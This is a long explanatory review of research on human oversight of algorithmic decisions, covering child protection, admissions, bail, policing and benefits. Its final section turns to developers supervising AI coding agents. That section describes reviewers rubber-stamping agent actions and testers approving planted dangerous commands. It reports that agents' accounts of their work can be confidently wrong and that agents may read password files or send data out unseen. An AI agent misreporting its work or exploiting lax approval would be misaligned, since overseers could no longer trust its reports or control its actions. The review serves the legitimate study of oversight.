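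Maria Fitzpatrick and colleagues ran a trial of a similar tool at another agency and found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates. The trial was too small, partly because of covid-19, to show whether children were safer.

### College admissions officers who were hardly swayed

If reviewers can improve on a score, they may also be able to protect people from arbitrary features of it. Two models can be equally accurate overall and still give the same person different scores, perhaps because developers trained them on data from different years. Nobody could justify admitting one student and rejecting another because of the year the training data came from.

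Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this at a highly selective US university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They built two models with the same inputs and method but slightly different historical data. Each model scored applicants from 1 to 10 on their predicted chance of admission. The models were about equally accurate but disagreed on more than 70 per cent of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see.

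Neither model was better than the other, so this design avoided the ethical problem of showing officers a score known to be worse. It also meant that chance alone decided whether officers saw the higher or the lower of an applicant's two scores.

Applicants whose files showed the higher of the two models' scores were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted, even when the models disagreed substantially. Admissions officers also read essays and recommendation letters, which the models did not use, and the university never admitted or rejected anyone on the score alone.

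This is good for applicants with unlucky scores, but it doesn't show that the officers used the scores well. They may have weighed them sensibly against everything else or hardly looked at them. Ignoring the scores would have protected applicants from their arbitrariness, but it would also have wasted any useful information they contained. Every application came with a score, so the experiment can't show how officers would have decided without one.

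Admissions also has no agreed right answer, so Lee and colleagues could not calculate *h* or *f*. They measured only whether the score influenced the decision. An organisation could use the same method wherever it has two equally good models, including in areas such as grant-making where people disagree about the correct decision.

### Judges and pretrial risk scores

US courts have used risk scores for years to help decide which defendants to release before trial. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, which predicts whether a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime if released. The judge received the assessment only in randomly chosen cases. The assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards.

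Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues later used the same trial to test whether the decisions became more accurate. They found no improvement in the judge's cash bail decisions, and they found that following the score alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge made. Both analyses cover only one judge, as Grimon and Mills point out, and another judge might have relied on the score much more.

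The small effect is less surprising given that judges can find much of the information in the assessment, such as the charge and the criminal record, in the case file. The assessment combines nine factors with simple rounded weights, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk scores. Pretrial tools also aren't especially accurate. An earlier review of six found that they scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on the accuracy measure used for Epic's sepsis model, on which guessing scores 0.5.

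Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the scores, and there is little evidence about when overriding them helps. Their review is not exhaustive, and nearly all the research it covers comes from the United States.

An average effect near zero can also hide large differences between judges. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang looked for these differences in "Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" (2023). As in all research on bail, they could not know whether a detained defendant would have returned to court, so they could see the outcome of a decision against the recommendation only when the judge released the defendant.

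To solve this, the researchers used the fact that judges received broadly similar mixes of cases but released different shares of defendants. Lenient judges' records show how defendants behave when released, including some whom stricter judges would have jailed. The researchers could use these records to estimate how an algorithm would have performed if it had released the same share of defendants as a given judge, and compare the two.

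Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. These judges resemble Reviewer B. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. Abolishing overrides would therefore improve most judges' decisions but worsen those of the best judges.

The result depends on how well the behaviour of defendants released by lenient judges predicts that of people who stayed in jail. It also uses pretrial misconduct to measure the quality of overrides, and judges may care about other things. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found a clear example of this in Virginia, where courts introduced risk scores for sentencing. As Lee and colleagues summarise their study, higher scores led to longer sentences, but judges were lenient to young defendants despite their high scores. Youth increases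 the predicted risk of reoffending, yet many judges regard it as a reason for mercy. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a short sentence may accept the tool's prediction but reject the longer sentence it implies.

Over time the Virginia judges used the scores less, and the public safety gains that the designers had expected did not appear. An evaluation in the first few months could have reached a different conclusion.

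### Whether reviewers know something the system does not

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi offer a simple explanation for these results. An algorithm predicts from recorded facts such as age, charges and earlier convictions. A judge knows those facts and may also know relevant unrecorded ones, such as whether the defendant shows remorse. But noise, including tiredness and the defendant's manner in court, can also affect the judge's decisions. A reviewer can improve on the algorithm only if the unrecorded information improves their decisions more than the noise worsens them.

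Meeting a person can give a reviewer both useful information and irrelevant impressions. A bail judge who sees a defendant in court may learn that a relative has offered a place to stay, or may dislike the defendant's tone. Angelova and colleagues found signs that the best judges in their study were more likely than the others to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking events.

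Academic advisers at Georgia State University clearly had such information. The university was one of 11 US institutions in a trial of an advising programme that combined software alerts about struggling students with regular meetings. It randomly assigned 520 students to specially trained advisers and 517 to ordinary advising. After four years, students in the programme had a grade average 0.16 points higher than the other group and had earned about six more credits.

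*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examined what the advisers contributed. Five advisers had logged 5,269 meetings and chosen from a list of 20 kinds of advice, such as correcting a schedule or seeking career counselling. The researchers compared students who looked alike in the university's records but got different advice. If advisers were only reacting to facts in those records, the choice of advice should have been unrelated to later results among similar students. A connection suggests that the adviser knew something that was not in the records.

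They found such connections for five kinds of advice, and estimated that advisers plausibly targeted two in three of their interventions using information unavailable to an algorithm. The advisers' written comments support this, since they mention money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances that would not appear in a student's academic record.

This is only plausible, because the connection could also appear if the advice worked equally well for everyone and advisers gave it out at random. Students who got it would then do better than similar students who didn't. Schechtman and colleagues acknowledge this and prove that this kind of data can't settle the question. With 20 kinds of advice and the usual 5 per cent threshold, about one would also be expected to pass by chance. The researchers didn't have the risk predictions that advisers saw at the time, so they had to use the student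 records an algorithm could have drawn on.

The trial can't show how much the advisers' judgement contributed to the better grades, because students in the programme got the alerts, the trained advisers and the extra meetings together. Georgia State was the only one of the 11 institutions with significant gains. Good advisers may be part of the reason, and if so, a university that bought only the software would probably see less improvement than it hoped for.

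Information helps only if the reviewer acts on it. AlgorithmWatch describes a psychologist in Castellón who went to the police in February 2018 to report threats from her husband. She had recordings in which he said they would all end up dead, and she said he had slapped their six-year-old daughter. The officer reported a low risk. A judge refused to bar the father from seeing the children, partly because of that estimate. Seven months later, the father killed both children.

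The officer could have raised the score. One case can't show why the officer didn't, but according to the mother's lawyer, the form did not yet deal properly with danger to children. An officer who treated the form as a complete list of what mattered would have left out the most important fact. Human reviewers are supposed to fill such gaps. Spain added an assessment of the risk to children in 2019.

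The same reasoning applies to the benefits office. A careful review could correct many errors if the clerk can see payslips and letters that the software never processed. A clerk who sees only the score and the figures behind it can catch a typing mistake but otherwise has little basis for disagreeing, so allowing 20 minutes per file would add a lot of work and probably very few good overrides.

### When overrides fall unequally on racial groups

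An override rate also hides the direction of the changes and whom they affect. In this invented example, a judge hears 500 Black and 500 white defendants and overrides 50 recommendations in each group:

| Defendants | Changed from release to detention | Changed from detention to release | Net change in people detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 Black | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| 500 white | 10 | 40 | −30 |

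The judge overrides 10 per cent of recommendations for each group, so a report on override rates by race would show no difference. But the overrides have raised the detention rate of Black defendants by 6 percentage points and lowered that of white defendants by the same amount.

A reform in Kentucky gave judges a recommended bail decision based on a risk score. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Alex Albright, who found that judges were more likely to override the recommendation and impose harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. Their discretion made the racial gap in pretrial detention wider than if they had followed the recommendations.

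In Allegheny County, discretion had the opposite effect. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared the hotline staff's decisions with those the algorithm alone would have produced. According to Lee and colleagues, the gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children was 9 per cent under the staff's decisions and would have been 20 per cent under the algorithm's. The smaller gap isn't necessarily better, because staff could have overlooked some Black children who needed help.

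Grimon and Mills could examine that possibility because they had hospital records. Without the score, social workers investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even after the researchers adjusted for risk. With the score, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children, and the researchers detected no resulting increase in harm. Only 4 per cent of the children in the trial were Black, however, so a modest increase could have gone unnoticed. The algorithm seems to have reduced the disparity in workers' decisions about Black children, but the researchers estimate that for Hispanic and low-income children, the algorithm alone would have led to more disproportionate investigation than the workers' decisions did.

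The opposite results in Kentucky and Allegheny County may come partly from how people made the decisions. A bail judge decides alone, often after a brief hearing, whereas the Colorado social workers had to explain their views to a team. In that trial, the tool reduced inequality more when the team was larger. But the places also differ in their laws, tools and populations, and nobody has compared individuals with teams using the same tool in an otherwise identical setting.

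VioGén's ban on lowering scores prevents one kind of unequal override, because an officer who disbelieves a woman can't reduce the protection her score requires. But the officer can still mark fewer indicators as present on her form. Lee and colleagues report that Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin observed a broader pattern in a US police department and a criminal court, where algorithmic tools tended to move discretion to less visible parts of the work. Detecting this in Spain would require comparing what women told the police with what officers entered on the form, because an override log doesn't record such differences.

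## Which working conditions make human review effective

Social workers in Colorado protected children better when they had a risk score, while most of the judges in one American study did no better than chance when they overrode the risk scores they were given. Rules on human oversight seldom distinguish between such situations. They require a reviewer but mostly leave the organisation to decide how long the reviewer gets per case, what they can see, and what happens to them if they disagree.

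### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts on how people should supervise government algorithms. Twenty of these restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful".

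Green argues that people mostly can't do what human oversight policies expect of them. Automation bias can make a reviewer overlook a problem because the system raised no alert, or follow a recommendation despite evidence against it. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Training helps, but the bias persists even after explicit instructions to check the system.

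Green also draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, and then ask a person to check the machine. This argument is weaker when the reviewer has information the machine lacks.

Green also objects that oversight rules make bad systems easier to adopt and let managers blame the reviewer. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. The officers did investigate badly, but they had not chosen the system, which the chief had admitted was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

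Courts can make a similar mistake. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consider COMPAS, a commercial score of the risk of reoffending, in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green considers this reasoning circular because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

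Green would replace these rules with institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify in writing that the use is acceptable, that the algorithm is trustworthy enough for the stakes, and that the decision doesn't depend too heavily on individual discretion. If the plan relied on human reviewers, the agency would need evidence from experiments, first with lay people and then with practitioners, that reviewers could do the job. Monitoring would continue after launch. The public or an elected body would approve or reject the plan before the agency could use the algorithm. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

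Green's claim about people's abilities now looks too broad. Much of the evidence behind it came from laboratories and American criminal courts, and the Colorado trial has since shown that staff can use a score well. Green's argument about blame still holds, because a manager can blame a clerk for an error whether or not review usually works. The Colorado trial also produced the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to collect. A small benefits office could hardly run such a trial alone, so it would have to share the work with other offices or go without the software.

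### Professionals and biased recommendations

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether professionals would correct a biased system. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants for jobs and loans. They added up sets of numbers for five minutes and decided how much of an invested loan to pay back. The researchers used the results to train models to predict who would be a good worker or borrower. The "generic" models used applicants' gender and nationality, and the "fair" ones did not.

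In summer 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if their choices performed well. One group had no AI, a second saw recommendations from a fair model, and a third saw recommendations from a generic model. The third group read a warning that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate, and their screen showed how gender and nationality affected each applicant's grade.

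| Group | Professionals | Effect on choices |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 460 | Favoured women and Germans |
| Fair model | 474 | No gender bias; nationality bias remained |
| Generic model, which favoured men and Germans | 477 | Discriminated against women and Italians |

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair models than the generic ones. Even when a model graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

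The generic models reversed the direction of the gender bias even though the professionals rejected nearly half of even the clear recommendations. An inspector looking only at the override rate would have been falsely reassured. Small effects on individual choices can add up to a large effect on a whole group of applicants. No individual could easily have noticed this from 12 pairs, so someone has to look at the combined results.

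*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a longer report on the study, lists as a main finding that overseers often accept an AI's bias when it fits their organisation's norms. This finding comes from interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers after the experiment. The volunteers saw themselves as representing their employer, put its interests before their own view of fairness, and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. The finding is plausible, but the experiment did not vary employers' norms, so it can't show how much those norms matter.

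The study took place online, with payments of a few euros and a "job" of adding numbers, although the EDPS calls it "field experiments". People filling a real vacancy might review more carefully, or they might feel more pressure to conform. The study does support Green on one point, since taking gender out of the model did more to prevent discrimination against women than asking professionals to supervise a model that used gender.

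### What expertise adds

Rules often require competent reviewers, but many experiments use members of the public. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) compared the two groups using a version of RisCanvi. Catalonia's justice department has used RisCanvi since 2010 to predict, among other things, whether prisoners will commit violent crimes after release.

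The researchers recruited 541 crowd workers, who do short tasks online for pay, and 68 people who studied or worked in relevant fields, 25 in data science and 43 in areas such as criminology, psychology or prison work. Each participant assessed 11 cases adapted from real records. Participants outside the control group made a prediction, saw the algorithm's, and could then revise their own.

The 68 recruits' average accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.71 after they saw the algorithm's prediction, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. In a round of the crowd study that used the same cases, one group rose from 0.58 to 0.67 and another from 0.61 to 0.62. Experts in crime and prisons changed 37 per cent of their predictions, crowd workers about 26 per cent and data scientists 13 per cent. The people who knew most about prisoners were therefore not the most reluctant to revise their predictions, though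 the recruits' first predictions also tended to differ more from the algorithm's.

The evidence for these gains is weaker than it appears. For the 11 cases, the researchers chose three people who had returned to prison and eight who had not. The accuracy measure compares each of the three with each of the eight, which gives 24 pairs, so an increase from 0.64 to 0.71 means ranking fewer than two more pairs correctly. Many differences between groups were not statistically significant. The algorithm alone scored about 0.75 on these cases, so the experts did not improve on it.

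In group discussions, the prison professionals said they sometimes "compensated" when filling in the form, raising one risk factor and lowering another until the final score matched their own view. The experiment could not measure this. As with VioGén, the official's judgement could therefore affect the result before there was any score to override. The professionals thought several experienced evaluators should use the tool together and check one another's work.

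### Time, workload, authority and incentives

Reviewers' skill matters little if their employer gives them no chance to use it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, each with a different level of support. The rules allowed advisers to override the category, but according to the EDPS, they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene. The EDPS also reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Because these problems occurred together, the case can't show which did the most damage.

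Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how incentives can undermine human review. Between 2016 and 2019, it compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent debt notices when the two did not match. Staff were responsible for checking the notices and could have stopped wrong ones. But management set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review. More time for review would probably not have helped much, because staff could have used it to issue more notices.

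There is no good evidence for a universal minimum time per case. Social media moderators often have only seconds to judge a post, which may be enough to recognise a photograph of a car but not to decide whether a threat is serious. The Colorado teams used a score well with only a few minutes per family.

An organisation can set reviewers' caseloads by timing careful reviews of a sample of its own files. If each file takes 20 minutes, a benefits clerk could review 21 in a seven-hour day.

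Review can also weaken as reviewers get used to a system. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), an opinion article by a social psychologist, describes research in which people relied more and more on systems that gave them direct answers, then missed even obvious mistakes when the systems later made them. If the same happens at work, an organisation that tests its reviewers only at launch will overestimate how well they do a year later.

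### Information and training

Reviewers can add most when they have information the algorithm lacks, but organisations more often give them an explanation of its output. The evidence that such explanations help is mixed. In a 2021 experiment cited by the EDPS, 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants for fictional patients were less accurate when they saw a wrong recommendation with an easily understood explanation.

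Explanations seem to help when checking them takes less effort than doing the whole task and when the reviewer has a reason to check. A benefits clerk can verify "Income exceeds the limit by €40" in seconds if it comes with a link to the payslip. The clerk can learn almost nothing about whether the decision is right from "Income contributed 0.31 to the risk score", even though it looks more precise.

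General expertise doesn't remove automation bias. In a 2023 study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Their accuracy fell when the suggestions were wrong, at every level of experience. The EDPS recommends letting reviewers experience a system's failures during training, which research has found can reduce the bias.

Staff also need to know which mistakes matter most. A bank may want fewer false fraud alerts, while a cancer clinic may accept many false alarms to avoid missing a tumour. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre study asked for this kind of guidance and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

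### When agreeing is easier than disagreeing

Many systems let reviewers accept an output with one click but ask for a written reason if they reject it. The EDPS mentions such explanations as a possible part of an operator's job, and they can help developers find faults. But they also make rejecting an output slower than accepting it. If a reason takes five minutes to write, a benefits clerk who rejects 20 of the day's 200 recommendations needs 100 minutes more than a colleague who accepts them all.

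*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with AI, found that they readily accepted suggestions they only loosely agreed with. Accepting was easiest, since rejecting a suggestion meant asking for another or typing something else. The temptation to accept is probably stronger for a reviewer with a queue to clear, though deciding a benefit claim is different from writing an essay.

Still, making overrides harder isn't always harmful. Child-protection staff in Allegheny County resisted faulty scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval to do so. Obstacles discourage both good and bad overrides, so they could improve the decisions of judges whose overrides are mostly no better than random, but would harm decisions in an office where the software makes many mistakes that staff can recognise. Green noted in 2022 that agencies already required written reasons and supervisors'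 approval for overrides, and called for research on whether these requirements helped.

Organisations could instead ask reviewers for a reason whichever way they decide. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students judged sound and flawed AI suggestions about a piece of writing, and some had to justify their decisions in writing. This requirement reduced the odds of accepting a flawed suggestion by about 73 per cent, but had little effect on how often students accepted sound ones. If 60 per cent of students would otherwise have accepted a flawed suggestion, this reduction in odds would lower that to about 29 per cent.

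A clerk may not respond like a student doing an exercise, and by the hundredth file may be pasting in the same sentence. Spending two minutes on a reason for each of 200 files would also take almost seven hours. Asking for reasons on a random tenth of the files, whatever the decision, would take 40 minutes and would not penalise disagreement.

Another option is to hide the recommendation until the reviewer has made a provisional decision. Some laboratory studies have found that this helps. In one round of the RisCanvi experiments, however, crowd workers who knew they would see the algorithm's prediction scored 0.58 on their first attempt, compared with 0.65 for a control group working without it. Portela and colleagues suggest that the workers expecting help may have made less effort. The control group had only 17 people, so the difference could also be due to chance.

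### Can oversight be designed to work?

In summer 2025, researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law met at Dagstuhl, a German seminar centre, to study how oversight could succeed. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025) lists four things a reviewer needs: relevant information, the power to change the result, enough self-control to stay attentive and act on their judgement, and intentions that fit the role. By this standard, the Polish advisers whose managers prohibited overrides lacked power, and Robodebt's targets gave staff the wrong intentions.

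Langer and colleagues treat oversight as the last of several protections and recommend measuring a system's results with and without it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of the seminar, adds that developers should share oversight with the person who reviews individual outputs by looking for patterns across many decisions. Such a check could have revealed the gender bias in the Joint Research Centre experiment.

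The EDPS takes a similar position and suggests practical measures such as outside audits and a second reviewer for critical decisions. A second reviewer helps most when the reviewers work independently. If each misses 60 per cent of errors, two independent reviewers would both miss only 36 per cent. But people who see the same misleading recommendation will often make the same mistake, so the real gain would be smaller. The office would also have to pay for every review twice.

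These researchers agree with Green more than their optimism suggests. Gaube and colleagues concede that the conditions for effective oversight "are yet to be understood" and that effective oversight may sometimes be beyond human ability. The EDPS says reviewers cannot make up for a defective system. They differ from Green mainly on what to do before there is good evidence. Green would make agencies wait, whereas the Dagstuhl group expects organisations to improve oversight as they learn from using it. Learning from use seems reasonable for a homework assistant but is much harder to defend for a system that leads to arrests.

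*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argued that designers overlook whether oversight is a decent job. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) then carried out one of the few long studies of oversight in a real workplace, reported in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. They followed eight tutors on a German university statistics course for three months. Each week the tutors reviewed at least five conversations between an AI homework assistant and some of the course's 159 students.

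The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their corrections changed anything. For the last few weeks, the researchers made six changes to the interface. A filter for choosing conversations made the task more interesting, and the tutors valued being able to share examples with one another. They still doubted whether the work mattered, because the course had used their feedback to update the assistant only once. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can fix this. They studied the tutors' experience but not how many bad answers they caught, so it is still an assumption that more satisfying work leads to better oversight.

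Few of the proposed remedies have had a proper test at work:

| Remedy | Evidence | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Give a team a score it is free to ignore | Fewer hospital admissions of children for injuries | Workplace, randomised trial |
| Require a supervisor's approval for overrides | Staff still resisted faulty scores, but there was no comparison with staff who needed no approval | Workplace, effect not isolated |
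| Let reviewers filter cases and share examples | More interesting work; effect on errors unknown | Workplace, eight tutors |
| Plant test cases among real ones | Routine practice in X-ray security screening | Workplace, but not for AI decisions about people |
| Ask for a written reason for every decision | Fewer flawed suggestions accepted | Experiment with students |
| Make reviewers judge before they see the output | Some gains, but possibly less effort at first | Experiments |
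| Train reviewers on the system's failures | Less automation bias, but not none | Mostly laboratories |
| Explain the system's output | Mixed, and harmful in some cases | Experiments |

Planted test cases deserve more attention than they get, because they directly measure the share of errors a reviewer catches, which an override rate cannot do. Security screeners who X-ray luggage occasionally see images of fictional weapons and learn immediately whether they caught them. The EDPS recommends this practice mainly to keep people alert. The benefits office could add ten invented claims with wrong recommendations to each clerk's monthly caseload without affecting any real applicant. A clerk who confirms every file in four seconds would miss all ten. If clerks still missed most of them with 20 minutes per file and the payslips in front of them, the office would have good reason to stop counting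 their review as a safeguard.

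## How people supervise AI agents at work

Suppose the benefits office replaces its scoring software with an AI agent, a system that plans and takes actions using software tools. The agent opens a claim, asks the employer for a payslip, updates the claimant's record, sends a rejection letter and stops the next payment. The clerk, who used to judge one recommendation per file, now has to judge five actions. The office can correct the record but can't unsend the letter, and a claimant whose payment is stopped may fall behind on rent.

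The actions also depend on one another. If the agent asks for the wrong month's payslip, the rejection letter may describe that payslip accurately and still be wrong about the claimant, and a clerk who sees only the letter is unlikely to notice. The agent can finish all five steps before the clerk has read about the first. Approval before launch is also a weaker check than it used to be, because an agent starts choosing its actions only after approval. At the German agencies, governance largely stopped at that point.

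*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at large companies. More than half said AI systems their teams used could act within set rules without routine review, or complete whole processes without human approval. The survey covered chatbots and older kinds of automation as well as agents, and managers may not know what their staff check. Most of the detailed evidence on how people supervise agents comes from software developers, who use them to write and change code.

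### What experienced developers do

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents daily, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. They described four forms of oversight work.

| Form | What developers do | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Control set in advance | Write standing instructions; list things the agent must never delete | Many feel they have little control anyway, and some never change the default settings |
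| Joint planning | Draft a plan with the agent; split the job into small tasks; write a piece of sample code | It is hard to know how much detail the agent needs |
| Live monitoring | Glance at the agent's log; stop it if it goes wrong | The agent's account of its work can be confidently wrong, and correcting it midway often fails |
| Review afterwards | Read the changed code; run tests; ask for corrections | There is a lot of code, and the developer didn't write it |

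Much of the work of supervising an agent happens before it starts. Developers split large jobs into pieces they could test separately, partly to make later review easier. The agent then finished each piece quickly, which may be why few developers watched it live.

Live monitoring seems to be more common in 2026. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, 57 per cent of whom said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 69 per cent of 107 software practitioners stayed involved while the agent worked, interrupting or redirecting it when necessary. The three studies asked different people different questions, but agents that run for longer do give their users more to watch.

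Developers found it hard to review code they hadn't written. One of the 17 spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change a font size. When asked to fix a mistake, the agent may change other parts of the code too, so the reviewer has to read everything again. One developer still read and approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. Others let the agent work freely on prototypes. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

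Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did all three researchers. The researchers had wanted a broader group, but confidentiality agreements made developers at other companies reluctant to talk. The five from elsewhere described similar experiences. Most interviewees had generous budgets for using agents, so the interviews provide little evidence about supervision at companies with tighter budgets.

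### Passed tests and other shortcuts

Few developers have time to read everything an agent produces. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts in how developers reviewed finished work:

- treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did;
- treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct;
- skimming the changes and the agent's summary for anything odd;
- trusting the agent on subjects they don't know well.

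A test checks only what somebody thought to test. Suppose an agent writes both the code that rejects benefit claims above an income limit and the tests for that code. If it wrongly counts a disability allowance as income in the code, it may make the same mistake in the tests, and they will all pass. One developer who saw this risk argued that people must take full responsibility for the tests. The developer also thought that if the tests were good enough, nobody would need to read the code.

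Trusting an agent on unfamiliar subjects is harder to justify, because developers then check its work least where they are least able to spot mistakes. One developer released a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same task and felt more confident when their answers agreed, although two agents can easily make the same mistake.

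The researchers see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair when the shortcut is a well-designed test, which can catch errors a tired reader would miss.

Tests and code review do not reliably reveal what an agent did while writing the code. An agent can read a file of passwords or send data to an outside service without leaving any trace in the finished code. Wu and colleagues therefore asked developers separately about reviewing code and approving actions. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 20 per cent of all developers logged or audited their agents' actions, so most would struggle to check them later.

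About a fifth of the developers often approved requests to read passwords or other sensitive files without looking closely, a habit that can be sensible for familiar, harmless actions. This result covers only the respondents whom the researchers judged to be genuine. They discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered suspiciously fast.

### How often people approve, interrupt or stop watching

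Anthropic makes Claude Code, a coding agent that can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents.

Anthropic suggests that many users approve requests by reflex. That may be right, but a careful user would also approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were for harmless commands. The figure for plans is also hard to compare with this one, because a developer may reject a decent plan just to adjust it.

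In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study and, in each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the command. An automated classifier designed to block risky actions stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 per cent).

Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. The drop may reflect fatigue, or the testers who reached 50 requests may have been those who clicked through fastest.

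The testers worked in a practice environment where they had nothing to lose, so developers at work may read commands more carefully. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it made the automated check the default for many subscribers in the same announcement. It did not say how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

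Many Claude Code users choose not to approve every action the agent takes. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without their approval.

As people gain experience with an agent, they become more willing to let it act without approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, published in February 2026, found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for users who had reached 750 sessions. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

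Experienced users may have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble, which could be a better use of their attention. However, users who have switched off permission requests can object only by interrupting the agent, so interruptions could rise even if nobody watched more closely. In addition, people who found the agent unreliable probably gave up long before their 750th session.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48 per cent of users said they read permission requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them and 21 per cent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and 40 per cent said they sometimes let agents run with little monitoring. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver something and read none of the code. Users probably pay less attention than these answers suggest, since few people like to admit that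 they don't read what they approve.

Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful. Wu and colleagues found that 70 per cent of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests.

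They also found that how much freedom an agent got depended far more on the developer than on the kind of work. Differences between developers explained about 28 per cent of the variation, while differences between activities such as testing and security explained only 2 per cent. If an organisation leaves these settings to its staff, a risky job may therefore get close supervision only if a cautious person is doing it.

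### How much checking fits into a day

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people with no professional software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. One group had to approve or refuse each of the agent's 18 actions, which took them 142 seconds on average, or about eight seconds per action. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for, and this group blocked about 60 per cent of those.

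The time that checking takes is:

hours needed = actions per day × seconds per check ÷ 3,600

| Actions per day | 8 seconds each | 30 seconds each | 2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 minutes | 50 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 400 | 53 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes | 13 hours 20 minutes |
| 1,200 (three agents) | 2 hours 40 minutes | 10 hours | 40 hours |

The numbers of actions are invented, but Anthropic describes developers facing dozens or hundreds of such decisions a day. Eight seconds may be enough to decide on a lounge pass, but a command that changes 40 files takes longer to understand. At two minutes per check, one person could check only 210 actions in a seven-hour day.

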